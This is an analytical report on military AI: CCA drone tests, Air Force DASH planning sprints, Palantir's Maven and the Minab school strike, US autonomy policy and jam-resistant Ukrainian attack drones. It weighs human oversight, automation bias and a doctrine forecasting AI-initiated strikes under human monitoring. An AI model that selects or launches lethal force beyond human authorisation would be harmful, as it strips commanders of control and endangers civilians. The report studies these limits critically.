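In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026), the Air Force said that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator, who is in command at all times, can decide to release one. But in the same announcement, General Dale White, who manages the programme, said that the aircraft could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

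The statements are consistent if an operator selects a target and orders the shot, and the software then carries it out. New Atlas describes the July test this way. The software found the target, locked on and calculated an intercept course. A supervisor on the ground then gave the order to fire, and the computer handled the release. If "parameters" instead meant an area and a type of aircraft to attack, the software would be choosing the target. Under Directive 3000.09, the first arrangement is semi-autonomous, while the second would probably need senior review.

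Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapon release, although New Atlas says a human gave the order because a US protocol forbids it. The Air Force has made it a principle of this programme that a human orders weapon release, and could revise that principle for a later version if senior officials approved.

A person also needs accurate information to give a sound order to fire. In July the target was beyond line of sight, and in a real engagement like that the operator would have to rely on sensors and data links to tell friend from enemy.

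In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A drone from the air. The pilot sent broad instructions, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The test involved only one drone, but the Air Force plans a fleet of 1,000, with 500 ready for combat by 2032, so it will presumably want to know how many drones a busy pilot can supervise.

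Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports that a YFQ-42 fired an AIM-120 from its internal bay in November. Both models were due to join crewed aircraft at the Emerald Flag exercise in December.

In its July announcement, the Air Force did not explain what a CCA does when jamming cuts its link and an operator can no longer be in command "at all times". The aircraft could fly home, circle until the link returned, or continue a task that involves no shooting. It could also finish attacking a target that the operator had already selected and still count as semi-autonomous. If it chose a new target itself, it would count as an autonomous weapon. Makers of attack drones that have no link must consider the same distinction.

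### Planning software beside human teams

The Air Force's other main experiments involve battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them with targets from a control centre or a radar plane. In the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), companies write decision-support software in about two weeks and then test it with battle managers in a simulated war. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 kinds of decision, and each early sprint covered one. Deb Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, gives the official account of the first two sprints in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) and *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.

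| Sprint | Decision | Developer teams | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, spring 2025 | Which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | 5 | Seven times faster with software | Errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use on a target | 7 | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; people made 3 in 16 minutes | Errors on a par overall; one tool about 70% valid |
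| DASH 3, September 2025 | A whole course of action | 7 | Under a minute; people took about 19 | Best tool 97% usable; people 48% |

The official releases on these three sprints give the number of developer teams but not the number of battle managers who took part. The results are hard to assess without that number, because a difference found with three crews is much weaker evidence than the same difference found with thirty.

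In DASH 1, battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. They responded to more problems and found three times as many valid solutions with the software. But they had already practiced on the first scenario, and the release doesn't mention a group that did the second one without the software. Practice may explain some of the sevenfold gain in speed, but probably not all of it.

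The speed figures for DASH 2 vary widely. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave the times in the table, which Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) converted into a 400-fold gain in plans per minute. The gain in waiting time is smaller, at 120-fold (960 ÷ 8). Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the experiments, put the gain at sixteen-fold in a statement to DefenseScoop, reported in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. An airman in the same article remembered the manual process taking about ten minutes. The software was clearly faster, but the figures are too inconsistent to support a particular multiple.

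### Plans that looked right

Claude warned that the plans from DASH 2 "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said the software might propose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor. Someone who knew the weapon but hadn't checked the weather could easily approve such a plan. Claude blamed the two-week schedule and expected developers to fix such errors with more time, but he still wanted a person to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

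The number of solutions makes checking them harder. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, an officer would need about 50 minutes to check the solutions to one problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of the 300 would be invalid.

The tools ranked their options, so an officer might examine only the first five. Checking those five helps if errors are scattered at random, but a program that ignores cloud could recommend infrared weapons in all of them.

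Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-network programmes, would limit each tool to a narrow task. Operators would then have "a fairly good intuition" of what the answer should look like and could question an odd result, he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. This is a sensible safeguard, but it gives up some of the benefit of software that suggests options its users wouldn't have considered. One sergeant at DASH 2 valued such suggestions because he hadn't been trained to use satellites or ships.

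The results of DASH 3 were much more favourable to the software. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" 97% of the time, against 48% for the human teams. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, the invented answers that language models sometimes give.

He added several qualifications in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents and had an hour under pressure, and people forgot details that the computer kept. The company with the best tool also cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewrote the text so its software could use it. None of the six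 companies' tools was ready for operations, and producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against human teams in general. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew, on problems the crews had trained for. The software might still win because it was so much faster.

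In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools from different companies. The first identified a situation, the second matched weapons or other resources to it, and the third produced plans. One captain said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 to 60 minutes that a single task used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Ohlund's staff had not finished analysing the data.

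Linking tools can also compound their errors. If three tools were each right 90% of the time, their errors were independent, and any error made the plan unusable, about 73% of plans would be usable (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### Why a team can do worse than its better member

In the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools*, Elizabeth Frost, who leads the DASH work at the Air Force Research Laboratory, predicted that human-machine teams will outperform any person or machine working alone. The headline figures from DASH 3 can't confirm or refute this, because they compare software with people, not with people using software.

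A simple calculation shows what could go wrong. An officer reviews plans from a tool that is right 97% of the time, rejects half of the bad plans and, by mistake, a tenth of the good ones. The officer replaces each rejected plan with a new one, which is usable 48% of the time. (Those two rejection rates are invented; the other figures are from DASH 3.)

- good plans that the officer accepts: 97% × 0.9 = 87.3%
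- plans that the officer rejects: 9.7% good + 1.5% bad = 11.2%
- usable replacements: 11.2% × 0.48 = 5.4%
- usable plans from the team: 87.3% + 5.4% = 92.7%

The team does better than the officer alone but worse than the tool. With a tool that is right only 70% of the time, the same officer would raise the share of usable plans to about 74%. Whether human review improves the average therefore depends on how skilled the reviewer is compared with the tool.

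However, a plan that wastes a missile and a plan that kills friendly troops both count as unusable. An officer who reliably caught the second kind could be worth having even if the total share of usable plans fell.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of the field for the Air Force, examined trust, bias, training and situational awareness. Quandt highlights the review's observation that members who perform well individually don't necessarily make a successful team. They also have to divide the work, notice each other's mistakes and know when to take over. The review's published scope excluded crewed-uncrewed aircraft teaming, so it is more useful for judging DASH than the CCA.

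The National Academies also expected AI to remain inadequate on its own in many complex and novel situations, and to need careful management by people. In DASH 3, the software did better than people on unfamiliar problems, which seems to count against this expectation, although a company's staff had carefully prepared the data for the winning tool, which is a kind of human management.

Too much trust in software leads to automation bias, a particular danger in targeting, while too little can waste a useful tool. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review of research, describes simulations of remotely piloted aircraft in which low trust in a software teammate led to worse cooperation, which lowered trust further. The War Zone reports that in a DARPA test several years ago, a pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

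DASH participants reported growing trust in the software. One lieutenant was sceptical at first but came to regard its plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That is encouraging, but an operator's confidence is useful only if it rises and falls with the software's accuracy, and testing this would require comparing the two.

People who rely on several tools also have to work out which one caused a bad result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies this problem with an aircraft game. Players take advice from separate "Offense" and "Defense" AIs and have 30 seconds for each decision. The researchers asked players how much they trusted each AI and whether they had wanted control over which targets the aircraft engaged. An officer using three linked tools would face a similar problem, particularly if a bad plan's effects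 appeared hours later.

Software could reduce the time a crew spends looking up missile ranges but increase the time it spends reviewing the options the software produces, leaving the crew as busy as before. The Air Force measured battle managers' workload during DASH 2, but its release gives no figures. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Frost as saying at a 2026 sprint that a well-designed team could free up an operator's "cognitive resources", but it gives no figures either.

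### Rules and the limits of a trial

The trials seem to have changed software much more than rules. The X-62A's training rules were already in force before its dogfights, as was the rule that a human must release weapons before the CCA's first shot. In DASH 1, developers had to keep their tools' recommendations within constraints such as the rules of engagement (ROE). After each sprint, the Air Force used the results to write requirements for future software. It has not announced any change to who may authorise force as a result of these experiments.

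The 2026 sprint that Frost described did include ROE that changed in real time, but the Air Force gave no results for this feature. Those results could become the most useful evidence from the series, because they would show whether a tool stops recommending an action once a commander has forbidden it, and how long it takes to stop.

A plan can also be tactically sound but outside the planner's authority. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that an Air Force battle manager can't order a space or cyber operation, only prepare the option for a general. The official account of DASH 3 doesn't make clear whether a plan had to respect such limits to count as valid.

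Combat would add difficulties that these trials left out or simplified. Simulated targets don't hide or turn out to be airliners. DASH used unclassified approximations of real weapons data, and in 2025 its staff introduced weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The X-62A flew against a friendly pilot who followed the same training rules, while an enemy would try to find and exploit the software's weaknesses.

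The Air Force could gather some of the missing evidence in peacetime. It could mix plans with known errors among good ones and count how many its officers catch, first with ten plans to review and then with 300. It could also have a CCA lock on to a simulated friendly jet and test whether the operator catches the error. The results would indicate how well a human decision to fire protects against software errors.

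## Project Maven: from sorting video to proposing targets

The planning tools in the Air Force's DASH sprints proposed attacks on simulated targets. The Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by Palantir, does similar work in real wars. It gathers intelligence, marks possible targets and passes each proposed strike from one desk to the next until someone approves or rejects it. Pentagon officials have praised its part in the 2026 air campaign against Iran. But officials who investigated the bombing of an Iranian school on the first day of that war believe some staff relied on it too much.

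### From drone video to a targeting system

Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work started Project Maven in 2017 and put a Marine intelligence officer, Colonel Drew Cukor, in charge. The first software picked out objects in drone video so that analysts did not have to watch all of it. Google worked on the project but declined to renew its contract in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir later took over.

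Cukor wanted the people who find targets and the people who attack them to use the same software. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, describes how Cukor found a partner in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which specialises in deploying at short notice. General Michael Kurilla, its commander, judged the project by how efficiently the corps could target, not by how much software the developers had finished. The shift to targeting took money away from intelligence analysis, which caused friction.

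The corps tested the software in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the U.S. Department of War, these began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters. Developers revised Maven in 90-day cycles, and soldiers tested the revisions, first in simulations and later with live rounds against practice targets. In a later exercise, a rocket-artillery unit received targeting data through Maven while it practised loading its launcher on to a transport aircraft.

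C4ISRNet reported that Kurilla took elements of Maven with him when he moved to Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. A five-year contract in May 2024 extended Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a formal programme with its own long-term place in the budget. By September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems, according to the department's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

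### The path of one target

Suppose a satellite photographs what might be a rocket launcher beside a warehouse (an invented example). Probasco describes how Maven would take such a target from the first image to an attack. Bloomberg's report in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), adds the people who traditionally review a target along the way, including imagery specialists, lawyers and operational commanders. The last column below is partly an inference from these two accounts.

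| Step | What the software does | What a person decides | What that person has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Highlights a shape in the image | Whether it is a launcher | The image |
| Fusion | Combines the image with other sources on a map | Whether they all describe the same object | Some of more than 150 data inputs |
| Nomination | Organises the candidates into a list | Whether to propose this one, and how urgently | The target's file and the rest of the list |
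| Legal and civilian-harm checks | Passes the file to reviewers | Whether the attack would be lawful, and what it might do to civilians | The file, and anything the reviewers look up themselves |
| Pairing with a weapon | Helps match a munition and a unit to the target | Which to use | The available options |
| Approval | Sends the request up the chain of command | Whether to attack | The request and the earlier reviewers' conclusions |
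| Strike and assessment | Sends the target to the firing unit and stores damage reports | Whether to fire, and later whether the attack worked | The order, then new images |

A person makes a decision at every step, but each decision depends on the ones before it, and the officer who approves the attack may never look closely at the first image. Maven also adjusts its display to the user's role and security clearance. This helps the corps share information safely with allies, but an analyst and a commander can see different information about the same target. If the analyst's screen shows when a photograph was taken and the commander's does not, the commander cannot tell that the photograph is too old.

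The rules of engagement (ROE) matter most in the legal check and the approval. If an authority has declared a force hostile, staff need only be reasonably certain that the launcher belongs to it. They need a recent image for a launcher that arrived this morning, but may rely on a years-old database entry for a building.

### Speed, staffing and accuracy

Probasco reported in August 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of the Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which many consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps had about 20 people in its cell, while the earlier cell drew on more than 2,000 staff.

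Maven probably does save a lot of labour, but the exercise does not show how much, and the figures do not mean that one person with Maven can do the work of a hundred. The corps was using simulated or practice targets, and Probasco does not specify what "performance" measured. The two numbers may also count different things, since the 2,000 seem to include supporting staff, while the 20 leave out the engineers who worked beside the soldiers and the companies that built the software. At least 21 companies took part, and interviewees put the number as high as 70.

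In 2024, Army leaders also hoped that units with Maven could make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. One person making all the decisions would have 3.6 seconds for each. If all 20 members of the cell shared them equally and did nothing else, each decision could take 72 seconds, but only one person would consider each target.

There is less evidence on accuracy. In tests before the war with Iran, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts working with the corps reached 84%. Developers had trained the software largely on desert images, and it did worse in other surroundings.

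A less accurate tool can still find more targets if it searches far more images. Suppose analysts can examine 200 images in an hour while the software scans 5,000, and each image contains one vehicle. The analysts would correctly identify 168 vehicles and the software 3,000. But the software would also get 2,000 wrong, and analysts would have to check all 5,000 results to find those errors, so their time would again limit the output.

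The figures from the war with Iran measure speed and scale, not how many of the targets were the right ones. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is an average of about 342 a day, though they struck more than 1,000 on the first day. According to the Los Angeles Times account, preparing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, and Maven condensed much of the work into several minutes.

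### What an approval is worth

Automation bias is hard to detect from a count of strikes. Researchers could measure it by giving two groups of officers the same target files, some containing mistakes, and showing only one group the software's recommendations. They would then compare how often each group made errors.

The recommendation could make the officers better or worse. Suppose that they get 20% of the files wrong when they work alone, 8% when the software gives them correct advice and 45% when it gives them wrong advice. (These error rates are invented.)

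- software that is right 84% of the time: 0.84 × 8% + 0.16 × 45% ≈ 14% errors
- software that is right 60% of the time: 0.60 × 8% + 0.40 × 45% ≈ 23% errors

Officers make fewer errors with the better software than they would alone, even though they trust it too much, but they make more errors with the worse software. In this example, the software makes no difference to the number of errors when it is right about 68% of the time. Its accuracy falls when forces move from a desert to a forest, so the same officers could make fewer errors with it in one campaign and more in the next.

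Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps seem to have handled this well. Many were sceptical at first, and one told Probasco in crude terms that the software did not work. Later, when they noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate, they turned it off. In one case a change in the weather had caused the problem, and developers improved the algorithm with the soldiers' help.

These soldiers had tested Maven repeatedly and could talk to the engineers. Most of today's users probably haven't had the same chance. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 did by September. At least half of the September users had therefore joined within about nine months, many during a war. Patriot crews in 2003 also used software they had rarely seen fail.

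Tempo adds to the problem, although seconds per target is too simple a measure. A missile-defense crew has to decide quickly because the incoming missile is moving. A headquarters that plans to bomb buildings next week can take longer over each one, unless someone orders it to have a thousand targets ready by the first morning of the bombing. A commander could change that deadline because it comes from the plan, but doing so would bring some military disadvantage.

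### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose the weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

On the first day, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. A US official and another person with knowledge of the targeting gave The Washington Post a similar account, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried.

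The error was years old. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and US databases still listed the site as military. Commercial satellite images indicate that by 2017 the site had been walled off from the base and had separate entrances. A 2018 image shows bright paint, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 a US analyst noticed changes and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting.

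Targeting staff used a satellite image that was about seven years old and did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. An image from around 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch, so this one may have been older than reported or too poor to show them, or somebody may have misread it.

People had several chances to catch the mistake. Three sources told CNN that officials had received repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cuts by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had shrunk Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the site. That review was not required but had become routine in recent years. Investigators are not sure it would have raised questions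 about the site.

Staff entered the school into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard site, along with other possible targets, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

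Both accounts could be true, because people can rely too much on software that works as its maker promised. Two people who knew Palantir's Pentagon contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often come to understand a tool differently. If so, perhaps neither the staff nor the software was checking whether the file was still correct.

Published accounts leave much of AI's role unclear, including whether software or a person moved the school up the list, whether any image-recognition program examined the site, and whether Maven showed users how old the intelligence was. In March investigators were asking whether an AI model or another data program was to blame, but officials told the New York Times that the bombing was human error either way, according to a passage quoted by Futurism. Early reports also pointed to Anthropic's chatbot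 Claude, which the military uses alongside Maven, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Claude apparently had no decisive part in selecting the target.

Maven did not create the false entry, and staff preparing the list by hand from the same database might have made the same mistake. But the work would have taken them hours instead of minutes, and someone might have asked for a newer image. On present evidence, AI probably made an existing error harder to catch. The claim of over-reliance comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished investigation, so it could change.

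Their report had been nearly complete for months when Hegseth's advisers told staff in the autumn that they planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was still under way. House and Senate defence bills both included language to force the report's release.

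Outside investigators have focused on the duty to verify a target, which applies whether or not AI is used. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

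On this view, a commander could not excuse the attack by pointing out that the software had raised no warning. The legal test is what people could feasibly have checked, and images that anyone can buy showed a playground.

### Would slower approval have caught it?

More time helps a reviewer only if they have something new to look at. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, eight because an analyst misread a recent image and 12 because the file is out of date. An officer who spends one minute on each file catches four of the misread images but none of the outdated files, because those look consistent. With two minutes per file, the officer catches six of the misread images. Now suppose that staff instead compare every site with a current public map, and this exposes nine of the 12 outdated files.

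Doubling the officer's time would remove two more errors, while the map check would remove nine, so more software could make human approval more meaningful. All of these numbers are invented, and with a different mix of errors the extra minute might help more. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, several targeting experts have suggested an automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing anything odd.

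After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. They are an improvement and make the earlier expectation of Central Command's staff partly correct, but they could also encourage people to check less themselves. Nobody has published how many errors the new functions miss.

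### Why Directive 3000.09 leaves Maven out

In a strike like the one on Minab, Maven helps propose the target, an officer approves it, and a Tomahawk flies to the coordinates. Directive 3000.09 does not cover Maven because Maven is not a weapon, and the missile does not require senior review because a person selected its target. This is true even if the software influenced the choice of target much more than the officer did.

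*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that the whole chain should count as a weapon system. They point out that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do rather than what it is made of, so software that combines sensor data, chooses what to strike and sends the order could qualify, just as a drone might. They would extend the definition to any "agent" with this ability, whether it sits inside a munition or runs on a server.

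Bondar and Mande use Ukraine as an example of why the software matters more than any one drone. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides there, and Ukraine has about 400 types. Software called Delta combines reports from drones, satellites and other sources and helps keep the drones from getting in each other's way. People still make the decisions to attack, but Bondar and Mande expect such software to take over more of those decisions. They want the United States to move faster towards autonomy.

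Under their definition, today's Maven would not be an autonomous weapon, because a person still approves each target, but it would become one if software could order a strike by itself. Counting the present chain as a *semi-autonomous* weapon would have more immediate effects. The chain would still not need senior review, but the directive's rules on testing and displays would apply. Testers would have to try Maven in realistic conditions, perhaps with some outdated files mixed in. Trained users would have to be able to tell which checks the software performs and which they must do themselves. Confusion about this seems to have contributed to the Minab strike.

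The main objection is that ordinary targeting rules already cover the problem. Commanders must verify targets, estimate harm to civilians and follow the ROE, whether a proposal comes from Maven or another source. The Joint Staff takes this position in its current targeting doctrine, which makes commanders responsible for following the law of war and the ROE regardless of any automated tool they use. A broad definition could also be hard to limit. Bondar and Mande's would cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which might include software that schedules fuel deliveries to bombers. If all such software needed weapons testing, useful corrections such as Palantir's new checks would take longer to reach users.

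Minab gives some support to both sides. The duty to verify already existed, and no new definition would have updated the database. But a duty on commanders does not guarantee that anyone has tested the software they depend on or explained its limits to them. A narrower rule might be enough. For any program that recommends targets, the department could require realistic tests and a plain statement of what the software does not check, without calling it a weapon. The House proposal on AI that influences decisions to use force could lead to a similar rule.

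### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The Joint Staff revised its doctrine for joint targeting, which sets out official procedures for deciding what to attack, in April 2026, a few weeks after the Minab investigation began. The revision is unclassified, but the department has not released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reporters reviewed a copy of the revision and described it in June.

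A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a change from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Joint Staff adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere it warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It also says that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and that the force needs "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it provides none.

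The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm. A spokesperson said the changes came from a process lasting several years, so they may be unrelated to Minab.

Asked about the document, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing present practice and the chapter concerns the future, so the reply does not contradict the doctrine. But it sounds like a permanent rule, and Directive 3000.09 contains no such rule. "Critical" is also undefined, and might cover every strike or only the decision to begin a campaign, after which software could work through a list of targets.

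The reply also does not address how well the person in the loop can judge a target. Several people normally handle a target before anyone fires, and the school in Minab went through such a multi-stage process.

If the Joint Staff's forecast comes true, software will order missile strikes while an officer watches and can cancel them. The missile would then no longer count as semi-autonomous, because no person would have selected its target. The exemptions for supervised weapons cover defence, so an attack on a distant building would probably need senior review even under the 2023 directive. The directive leaves unclear whether the office that runs the software or the service that owns the missile would have to apply for this review. A new version could assign that duty or redefine the terms so that nobody has it.

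## Attack drones that must work without a radio link

An officer supervising a strike remotely can cancel it only while the link to the weapon works. In Ukraine, jammers often cut the link to a small attack drone just before it reaches its target. Ukrainian engineers have responded with software that lets the drone finish an attack a pilot has begun. The US Defense Department is also buying attack drones, and its officials want future ones to do more by themselves. If a drone searches for its own targets while out of contact, a commander has to set the rules for using force before launch, because nobody can change them afterwards.

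### How a drone loses its pilot

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how these drones lose their radio link. (Its author, Kateryna Bondar, formerly advised the Ukrainian government and later co-wrote *Defining Autonomy*.) A jammer broadcasts powerful radio noise on the drone's frequencies and drowns out the pilot's commands. Russian units place portable jammers, each covering a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, around valuable equipment and use larger ones to disrupt whole areas. Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones, and hills or buildings can also block the signal.

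Even a working link can be slow. With a delay of two to three seconds, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres before the pilot's correction takes effect.

Terminal guidance, which Ukrainians call last-mile navigation, takes over for the final approach. One widely used system, the VGI-9, works like this:

1. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, so that an enemy who captures the drone can't use its targeting functions.
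2. The pilot flies towards the target area while the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the link starts to fail, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed zone.
3. The pilot finds a target, checks it on an enlarged image and locks on.
4. The drone's computer tracks the target and flies into it. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections.

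Suppose the pilot locks on to the truck from one kilometre away, the average range in combat, and the drone flies at 20 metres a second (an invented speed). The drone hits after 50 seconds and spends the last 15 within 300 metres of the truck, where jamming blocks the radio link. If civilians gather around the truck during those 15 seconds, the pilot can't steer the drone away.

Under US policy, a drone that locks onto a truck chosen by its operator is semi-autonomous, while one that searched an area and chose a truck itself would probably need senior review, though the two might use almost identical equipment. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, sells a module about the size of a bar of soap that recognises tanks, artillery, infantry and civilian cars, and locks on from a kilometre away. The company is also working towards drones that would find and attack targets within a set zone without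 any communication. A drone using lock-on hits less than a minute after the human decision, whereas one that searches for its target could hit an hour after it.

Fibre-optic cables are an alternative to autonomy because radio jamming can't affect them. Both sides use them to steer drones, although War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that countermeasures are already in development.

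### How often the drones hit

CSIS gives these success rates for attack missions:

| Who or what guides the drone | Missions that succeed |
|---|---|
| A typical pilot | 10–15% according to front-line operators; 10–20% in the study's findings |
| A highly skilled pilot | 30–50% |
| Autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance | 70–80% |

Breaking Defense (2025) repeated the study's own summary that the improvement was "three- or four-fold". That fits a pilot who succeeds 20% of the time without the software. For one who succeeds 10% of the time, the gain would be seven- or eight-fold, and for a highly skilled pilot it might be less than double. The software therefore helps weak pilots most, which matters to an army short of people. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

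The figures come from interviews, not a published count of missions. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, which gives them some support, but the companies sell the equipment. Pilots may also save the better drones for clearer targets or better weather. "Success" is loosely defined, since operators expect a hit within a "reasonable impact radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it. The rates also don't show how often a drone locked on to the wrong thing.

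The study also reports that crews using autonomous navigation often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the first figure, since a 75% success rate would require an average of about 1.3 drones per target (1 ÷ 0.75) and a 12% rate about 8.3. But the same people probably supplied both figures, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

### What Ukrainians mean by human approval

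CSIS found in March 2025 that people still made the decision to attack and that operators could override the autonomous functions. But an operator can't override a drone through a jammed link, so in practice people exercise control mostly by choosing the target before lock-on. The Ukrainian military's long-term aim is to automate all the work that supports combat, from intelligence gathering onwards, and leave people only the decision to engage.

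Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, and its officials and companies often use "autonomous" for anything without a crew. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and drones, all steered remotely by people. GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reports Bondar's view that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield.

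*Ukranian Drones*, a reposted press feature, describes 2025 as the beginning of the era of attack drones that work without a radio link. It reports that drones with new autonomous features were used in combat daily that year, and that one model, the Bumblebee, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions, according to its manufacturer. In one attack, a Bumblebee hit a warehouse that human-piloted drones had missed.

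The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because the feature calls the Bumblebee semi-autonomous. The principle that a person approves the target doesn't seem to have changed much, but more attacks now continue after that person can no longer stop them. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year, so their use had plenty of room to grow.

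### From Replicator to LUCAS

American drones had trouble with jamming too. The US company Skydio designed its X2 reconnaissance drone to military requirements dating from the early 2010s, when US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little jamming. The X2 used fixed frequencies, and Russian jammers in Ukraine shortened its range and broke its communications. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement that could resist jamming and fly without GPS.

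Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced a much larger effort, Replicator, in August 2023. It was meant to field several thousand cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). Officials insisted that people would always be in control, but experts told Bajak that faster data processing would turn people into supervisors, especially if the military used drones in swarms.

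Replicator's goal is much better documented than its results. In January 2026, *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, still described it as an effort to speed up the production of thousands of autonomous systems and gave no count of deliveries. Even a delivery count would not show how many of the vehicles could choose a target.

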